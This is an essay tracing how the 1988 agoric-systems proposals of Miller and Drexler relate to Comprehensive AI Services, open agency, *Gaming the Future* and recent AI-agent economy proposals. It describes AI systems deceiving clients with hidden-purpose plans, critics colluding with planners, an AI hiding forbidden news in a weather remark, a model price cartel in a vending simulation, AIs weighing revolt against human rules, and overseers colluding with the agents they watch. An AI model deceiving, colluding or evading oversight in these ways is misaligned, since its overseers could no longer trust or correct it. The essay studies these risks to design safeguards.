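Some services would still be powerful enough to deceive people, for instance by recommending a plan with a hidden purpose. Drexler proposed that several systems compete to suggest plans while others look for faults in them. If each of ten critics independently has a 50% chance of exposing a deception, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024.

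The critics might collude with the planners, but Drexler thought designers could prevent this by using many different systems that each make a single decision, know little about the others' circumstances, and can be exposed by any one defector. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do.

He also suggested a way to remove an adviser's reason to manipulate its client. Suppose a plan is worth 10 units if the client follows it. An honest description persuades half of all clients, and an exaggerated one persuades 90%. If developers score the adviser by average results, exaggeration raises its score from 5 to 9. If they count only the cases in which the client follows the advice, it scores 10 with either description.

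### What connects the two proposals

The 2019 report does not cite the 1988 papers or Hayek. It mentions prices and markets only in passing, devotes none of its 40 sections to them, and does not propose that services pay each other. The lack of citations doesn't rule out influence from the earlier work, because Drexler wrote in the preface that he had made little effort to give proper credit for ideas.

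The documented connections are personal. Drexler thanked almost 50 people for comments, including Miller and an Eric Tribble, probably Dean Tribble of Agoric, whose first name is Eric. He also borrowed a phrase from Chip Morningstar of AMIX for ideas that are obvious once somebody points them out. The method for getting honest answers goes back to the conversation with Minsky, who encouraged Drexler to write it up, but Drexler put this off for more than 25 years. The method therefore dates from soon after the 1988 papers, though he did not trace it to them.

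The two proposals compare as follows:

| | Agoric systems, 1988 | Comprehensive AI services, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | An object that keeps its own state | A service performed for a client |
| Coordination | Prices and voluntary trade | Developers, and services that manage other services |
| Ownership | Objects hold resources and can keep earnings | Little discussed, but companies and research groups run the systems |
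| Restraint | Protected property, reputation and competition | Limited tasks, testing, rival critics and human oversight |
| Location of intelligence | The market as a whole | The whole set of services, including those that build services |

The strongest resemblance is in the last row. Drexler described the global economy as a diffuse intelligent system, much as he and Miller had described society. He also thought a system of services would tend to preserve itself and acquire resources without any program planning this, because people keep useful software and scrap the rest. Under the 1988 proposal, objects without customers would similarly lose their storage.

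Some of the resemblance arises because both proposals build on ordinary software engineering. Drexler listed encapsulation among the practices his model follows. Someone starting from those practices might have arrived at something like comprehensive AI services without having heard of computational markets.

The two proposals differ on how easily knowledge can be gathered. Miller and Drexler wanted programs to make their own decisions because what each program knew was hard to gather in one place. In 2019, Drexler treated the ease of pooling experience as a great advantage of AI. His services could all belong to one company, so they did not need prices to coordinate the plans of strangers. He thought his model would fit whether AI research stayed spread among many groups or became concentrated in one.

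Costs also have a different purpose in comprehensive AI services. In an agoric system, the price of memory should reflect what other programs would do with it. Drexler suggested that developers could discourage a system from planning beyond its task by penalizing its use of computation during training, at a rate unrelated to the computation's real price.

By 2019, Drexler had also become more worried about what customers choose. *Markets and Computation* predicts that consumer choice will make a computational market serve human purposes, perhaps better than anything programmers could plan. Drexler later warned that if developers compete for demand, the most appealing advice will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. The 1988 design relied on customers to drive out bad sellers, which they won't do if they like what harms them.

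Comprehensive AI services keep two parts of the 1988 proposal, the idea that many limited programs can be more capable together than any one of them and the use of competition to check quality. They leave out the prices, the currency and the property rights of programs. They do not meet the 1988 papers' definition of an agoric system, though someone could run them as one.

### Would people build agents anyway?

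Shah (2019), a summary of the report also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, presented the model as predicting that AI would surpass human abilities before any single general agent existed. That prediction could be right even if such agents came soon afterwards, so much of the argument was about whether anyone would want them. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had discussed the ideas with Drexler and took them seriously but doubted many of the conclusions. He noticed a parallel with Drexler's work on nanotechnology, where Drexler had come to favor precise manufacturing over self-replicating machines.

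Running a company is a hard case for the model. The work has no natural end, and a decision about hiring may depend on what a customer said last month. One agent that tracks all of this might do better than a dozen services that pass each other summaries. Drexler replied that an AI system able to make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options to a person. Speed matters in guiding a missile or trading shares, but leaders usually have time to think about strategy. This is convincing for a few large decisions a year, but less so for the thousands of smaller ones that together determine a company's direction, because reviewing them all would take up the time the AI was supposed to save.

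The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools. A tool that only gives recommendations has to wait for a person to act on them, so customers will pay more for a system that acts by itself. He thought agents would also become more intelligent, because choosing which data to collect or which calculation to run next is a kind of action, and a system can learn to do it well.

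Drexler's model has room for agents that perform limited tasks, so Branwen's argument refutes it only if competition also favors agents with open-ended goals. One such goal is making money. Better services may be enough for the economy as a whole, but someone who wants to get rich has a strong reason to want an agent that earns money without supervision. Drexler acknowledged that people might well build agents to maximize money and that this would cause particularly difficult problems. He imagined such a system, with internet access, betting that share prices would fall and then crashing a power grid. Programs in the direct market of 1988 would have kept their earnings and used them to multiply, so the earlier proposal would have encouraged a kind of agent that he later considered dangerous.

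### Can a set of services act as one agent?

Even if nobody builds such an agent deliberately, a combination of services might behave like one. Suppose a company uses separate services to propose products, write advertisements, set prices and measure profit. Every week, a program keeps whatever raised profit and discards the rest. Each service has a limited task, but the loop selects for profit indefinitely, and it may come to keep misleading advertisements even though nobody asked for them.

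Drexler argued that it is a mistake to treat a group of systems as a single agent. Its members can compete or criticize each other, and a person can consult one of them about another's work. But he accepted that services could develop agent-like behavior together without anybody intending it, and called for more study of how to avoid this. In the example, the danger comes from the rule for choosing what to keep, so somebody has to limit the loop as well as each service's task.

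In 2023, Drexler developed his answer into the open agency model, in which people would carry out important tasks through organizations of AI systems with separate roles instead of through one opaque agent. If a hospital wanted to shorten its waiting times, for example, some models would suggest plans and others would criticize them. The staff would choose a plan, and further models would carry it out in steps that people could check. The arrangement could tolerate some faults, because one unreliable model would not control the whole task.

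In this arrangement, a goal is an instruction given to the models that make plans. People can change the goal by giving a different instruction, whereas an agent with its own goal might resist. However, corporations and ant colonies also consist of replaceable parts, and they can be very hard to redirect. Separate roles make change possible only if the people in charge can still see what is happening and have the power to stop it.

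The researcher davidad sketched his own version in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In a note added in March 2024, he wrote that his plans for Safeguarded AI, a program at the British research agency ARIA, had largely replaced the sketch, but that he still considered the program an open agency architecture. Drexler has kept to his general view in his essays since 2024. He treats AI as a resource that people can shape and combine, and denies that a highly capable system must have desires of its own.

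### The 2019 claims in late 2026

AI research has become automated much as Drexler expected. AI companies use their models to write most of their code and to do a growing share of their research. People and many programs in a laboratory work together on the next model, rather than one program rewriting itself in isolation. Learning is also still largely separate from use, since companies train a model centrally and then run many copies of it.

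Drexler's expectation that AI systems would be specialized has held up badly. He thought it implausible that training a single system would be the best way to get witty conversation and skillful driving, and he expected a translation system to reliably lack unrelated abilities. Today a single general model can translate a letter, write a program and plan a business. His own point about spreading the cost of training helps explain why. If a general model costs $1 billion to train and can do 1,000 kinds of work, that is $1 million for each kind. Training 1,000 specialists at $2 million each would cost $2 billion.

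This removes one of the protections he was counting on. Developers cannot assume that a model used for translation can only translate, so they have to restrict what it can access and check what it does. Open agency suits general models better because it limits their roles without requiring their abilities to be narrow.

General models now often work in large teams, in which one agent divides up a job and others do the parts or review the results. This supports Drexler's expectation that complex work would have a visible structure. But the agents are often copies of the same model with different instructions, and they may miss the same errors. If ten critics each have a 50% chance of catching a deception, it gets past all of them once in 1,024 attempts when they are independent, but half the time when they all succeed or fail together. Drexler had called for diverse critics for this reason.

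Drexler's claim that agents would offer no compelling value is harder to judge, because he meant self-modifying agents with open-ended goals. Demand for agents in the ordinary sense is strong, as Branwen predicted. Most of these agents work on tasks that people give them, which fits Drexler's model. But in the experiments where models ran businesses, the models had the open-ended goal of making money. They mostly lost money when they served real customers, so the experiments show that people want to try such agents, but not yet that the agents are worth having.

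The evidence on collusion is mixed too. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, one price cartel included models from three different companies, so diversity among the models did not prevent it. But one member immediately broke the agreement, which fits Drexler's view that collusion is fragile. The simulation did not meet most of his conditions for preventing collusion, because it had only a few sellers, who could talk to each other and competed day after day. Many markets have those features, so a market among programs would need other protections.

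## How did the proposal shape the idea of a decentralized civilization with AI?

Miller kept the markets and property rights of the 1988 proposal, unlike Drexler in his 2019 report, and extended them from software to all of civilization. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), by Christine Peterson, Miller and Allison Duettmann, argued that advanced AI should arrive as many systems with different owners, which trade with each other and hold each other in check. Peterson co-founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technologies, and Duettmann is its chief executive. The three expanded the argument into a book, *Gaming the Future* (2022).

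The 2017 paper quotes the thought experiment about an industrial civilization in a box from the 1988 paper *Comparative Ecology*. In the revised version of *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann (2024) credits Miller and Drexler with first working out the book's key ideas. The acknowledgments also thank Vernon Smith, Chip Morningstar of AMIX, and Dan Finlay, who had proposed the escalator for Ethereum.

### Many AIs instead of one ruler

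Like Drexler, Peterson and her coauthors were answering Bostrom's scenario of a single all-powerful AI. Bostrom's main remedy is to give that AI the right goal beforehand. Somebody would then have to decide what people really want, which philosophers have failed to settle in thousands of years. Peterson and colleagues replied that anyone able to choose such a system's goal could instead prevent the takeover and release the technology to many parties at once. Their argument builds on the 1988 papers as follows:

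| Step in the argument | Already in the 1988 papers | New |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization is a superintelligent system whose members have different goals | Society is arguably the most intelligent system known | It already serves human interests, though imperfectly |
| Voluntary exchange under secure rights tends to leave each party better off | Objects trade only by consent | The rule has to cover physical force as well as software |
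| Advanced AIs can join as further participants | Programs own resources and keep their earnings | The AIs may surpass people at everything |
| People should therefore strengthen the rules, not build one aligned ruler | Objects choose among competing sets of rules | This is a strategy for surviving advanced AI |

They took the US Constitution as a model. In their account, the framers mainly wanted to avoid tyranny, so they set institutions against each other and accepted that government would be slower. On this view, AI developers should likewise try to avoid the worst outcomes rather than seek the best one.

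The reply to Bostrom has a gap, because AIs with different owners won't necessarily have different goals if they are all copies of one model with the same hidden flaw.

A single goal does not require central planning. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post by Bayesian Investor responding to the book, uses the example of companies that give their employees shares. The shares unite everyone around profit, so managers can leave employees more freedom in how to pursue it. Google's market for quotas also had one owner and many decision-makers. An AI ruler could run a market too, so the real objection to such a ruler is that it might have the wrong goals.

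### Getting an AI to do what it was asked

Peterson and her coauthors describe civilization as a network of people, companies and programs making requests of each other. They list six ways to get a request carried out faithfully. Suppose someone wants a program to book a trip for under $500. They can choose a program carefully, inspect its code, give it access to only $500, explain the request clearly, pay it when the booking is complete, and check the result. Limited access comes from capability security, while payment and reputation come from the market proposed in 1988.

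These methods cover each other's weaknesses. A spending limit cannot stop the program from taking a commission to choose a worse hotel, but a comparison with other hotels might reveal it. Peterson and her coauthors claimed that the approach works however intelligent the program is. That is true of a limit the program cannot break, but less true of inspecting and checking, because a more capable program can hide more.

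Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book, gives an example from research by de Witt and colleagues. An AI had bad news about Microsoft that it was not allowed to reveal, but was allowed to discuss the weather. When somebody asked it about investing in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. People could not make sense of this answer, but another AI worked out the bad news from it.

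### Does voluntary trade leave everyone better off?

A change is Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Peterson and her coauthors argued that voluntary exchange tends to produce such changes, because people agree only to trades they expect to benefit from.

But a trade can harm someone who takes no part in it. Suppose a company pays a translator $30 an hour, then finds an AI that does the same work for $1. The company saves $29 and the AI's owner earns $1, but the translator loses $30, even though nobody forced anyone to do anything. Displaced workers have often found other jobs, but they may not if AI can do those jobs too.

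The meaning of "voluntary" is also unclear. Bayesian Investor asks whether the waste heat from a huge population of AIs would count as something done to people without their consent. Governments and some Amish communities already disagree about whether buggies on public roads must carry bright orange safety triangles. Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, the book's last chapter, accepts that the meaning of "voluntary" is negotiated and will change. The protection that a standard of voluntariness gives people therefore depends on their bargaining power, which they may lose.

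### When human labor loses its price

In the 1988 design, programs got their money ultimately from human users, and a program could go broke without hurting anyone. If AIs own assets and trade mainly with each other, they no longer need human customers, and people without wages still need a way to pay for food.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control this way without any AI seizing power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers and taxpayers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. The effects can reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can still use their wealth to influence laws.

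Peterson and her coauthors had anticipated the economic part of this problem. They wrote that civilization serves people who have skill or capital to offer, and that human skill may eventually be worth little or nothing, so they proposed making sure that everybody owns capital. They expected AI to make the economy grow extremely fast and returns on capital to be high, so each person would need to own less. Someone who needs $20,000 a year has to own $400,000 if capital earns 5%, but only $40,000 if it earns 50%.

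To provide the capital, they revived a proposal from Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. On "Inheritance Day", everyone alive would receive an equal, tradable share of the unclaimed resources in space. Nobody would have to give anything up, so they expected less opposition than to taxing the rich. A trust would hold most of each share and release it gradually, in case people made foolish early sales. They admitted that nobody knew how to define an equal share. A claim to a distant asteroid also pays no income until somebody can use it, and a displaced worker who sells it early may get very little.

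Even people with capital could fall behind. Suppose a person and an AI start with the same wealth and both earn 10% a year. The person spends 4 percentage points of that return on living expenses, while the AI reinvests everything. After 50 years, the person's wealth has grown 18-fold and the AI's 117-fold, so the person's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 14%. The person is much richer than before, but the AI can outbid them for land or electricity.

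*Iterate the Game* accepts that something like this would happen. It quotes Robin Hanson's calculation that if income doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, but the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Growth must therefore slow, and whoever multiplies fastest will make up most of the population and live near subsistence. Foresight Institute replies that subsistence need not involve suffering, and that those who choose not to multiply could keep pockets of wealth far larger than today's world, but only as long as the majority respected their property.

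*Welcome New Players* adds that people and AIs could still gain from trade even if AIs were better at everything, because each side could specialize. This is correct, but it does not guarantee people a living wage. If an AI can do an hour of somebody's work for 2 cents, nobody has a reason to pay that person more than 2 cents for that hour. The instant copying of "workers" that Miller and Drexler had welcomed could make AI labor this cheap.

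### Why would AIs keep the rules?

*Iterate the Game* argues that future intelligences will keep the rules they inherit if they expect to do better under them than by overthrowing them. Suppose the rules leave AIs with 90 units of resources and people with 10. A successful revolt would give the AIs all 100 units, and a failed one would leave them with nothing. If they care only about resources, a revolt is worth trying only when its chance of success is above 90%. A lone AI would have a far lower chance if all the others resisted it, but AIs acting together might pass that threshold.

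Bayesian Investor sees a serious danger that AIs could treat each other fairly while acting toward people like a government that nobody can restrain. The Constitution works partly because politicians have a limited ability to collude, whereas AIs may be able to read each other's code and exchange their internal data directly. For comparison, cats have been successful at getting people to feed them and take them to the vet, but people also cooperate to have cats spayed, and cats have no say in it.

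The book acknowledges that AIs may be better than people at making binding commitments to each other. It recommends strengthening the human side, for example with AI assistants that find partners and negotiate for their users. This works only if the assistants don't collude with other AIs. Bayesian Investor wanted to add the precautions against collusion that Drexler proposed in 2019, and estimated a 50% chance that they would allow enough time to find a more stable solution.

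### Who enforces the rights?

In an agoric system, the operating system protects property in a way that programs cannot override, but people have no equivalent protection against physical force. Peterson and her coauthors proposed an "active shield", a network of automated defenses that would monitor possible attackers and each other, and act against any defense that malfunctioned. To protect privacy, the defenses would reveal information only if they detected warning signs that people had agreed on in advance.

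Such a shield would hold what the paper calls "an effective monopoly of force". If the watchers stopped being independent, the shield would become the single ruler that its designers wanted to avoid. They wanted an open design that all parties would deploy at the same time. But whoever could build it first might attack instead, and fear of such an attack gives everyone a reason to strike early. "We see no simple answer to this challenge," they wrote. The book describes the same danger with AI: merely believing that a rival is about to take over could start a war.

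Attack may also take less effort than defense. If a program has 1,000 security flaws and its owner fixes 99% of them, ten are left, and an attacker needs only one. Peterson and her coauthors proposed avoiding this contest by building software without such flaws. Their best example was seL4, an operating system core that researchers have mathematically proved secure. The proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, but it assumes that the hardware works as described.

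They were pessimistic about whether people would pay for this security, since even a 3% increase in cost makes wide adoption very unlikely. Processors whose owners could check them for hidden back doors would cost at least 10 times as much to run as ordinary ones. Ethereum doesn't depend on any one machine's hardware, but it costs at least 10,000 times as much as those checkable processors, so a calculation that costs 1 cent on an ordinary processor would cost at least $1,000 on Ethereum.

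Even Ethereum's rules depend on people. In 2016, attackers used a bug in a program called The DAO to take ether worth $60 million. Most of the community then switched to a new version of the network in which the theft had not happened. Peterson and her coauthors called the switch a terrible precedent, because the code was supposed to be the law. The episode shows that the operators of a blockchain's computers decide, by agreement, who owns the property on it. If AIs ran most of those computers, they would have that power.

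### Economies with a barrier around them

More recent proposals deal with AI agents that companies are already deploying. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) surveys how such agents might change markets and what institutions they would need. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed specific rules.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposed markets much like those of 1988, although it cited neither *Markets and Computation* nor Hayek. Agents would bid for processor time, data and tools, and build reputations through signed records of their work. If one agent answered a user's question with help from three others, credit would pass back along the chain, much like the royalties that Miller and Drexler wanted.

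The largest addition is a barrier between the agents' economy and the human one. In the 2010 "flash crash", automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices, and a crash among AI agents could spread in the same way. The agents might therefore use their own currency, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money. If they held currency worth $1 billion and could exchange only 1% of it a day, at most $10 million a day could flow out in a panic.

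Miller and Drexler instead wanted a system open to everyone. Tomašev and colleagues accepted that a completely sealed economy would be useless. They also expected that, without deliberate action, agents would trade freely with the outside world. No single company or government can prevent this, because the barrier between the agents' economy and the outside world depends on what all of them do.

They would also give every user the same budget, following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose Ann and Bob each receive 100 units, an hour of processor time costs 10, and a search of a private database costs 5. Ann buys 10 hours, while Bob buys 4 hours and 12 searches. Each could have afforded what the other bought, so neither has reason to envy the other. In the 1988 design, a rich user could outbid a poor one. Equal budgets would require users to prove that they were real and distinct people,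 because otherwise one person could collect many budgets.

A more capable agent will spend the same budget better, as happened in Anthropic's market among its employees, so equal budgets do not guarantee equal results. People without an agent would get nothing.

When several agents cause harm together, it may be impossible to tell which one was at fault. A later proposal would make the whole group legally responsible, like a corporation. Miller and Drexler had relied on reputations and bonds, which work best when a customer knows who did the damage.

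People could not supervise such a market alone. If it had a million transactions a day and each took two minutes to review, it would need more than 4,000 full-time reviewers. Tomašev and his coauthors propose that AI overseers watch everything and pass suspicious cases to automated judges, which could freeze accounts. Only the hardest cases would go to people. If those were one in 10,000 transactions, one person could review them all in half a day. The arrangement assumes that the AI overseers do not collude with the agents they watch.

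Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, cited Drexler's comprehensive AI services as a precedent. They treated the collective intelligence of many agents as a hazard, whereas Peterson and her coauthors had seen it as a protection. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyze them, and a fourth assign the work and write the report. Together they can do what none of them can do alone. With enough different skills, such a group could become generally intelligent without anybody noticing.

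The paper recommends watching for groups of agents that can do what no single member can. It also recommends routing outside data through approved channels and having people check the agents' actions before they affect the real world. These checks would slow the market down, and businesses would have a reason to avoid them.

People might belong to such a group too. AIs could set its goals and hire people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work. If those people freely agreed to their contracts, the arrangement would satisfy the rule of voluntary exchange, even though people no longer chose the group's goals.
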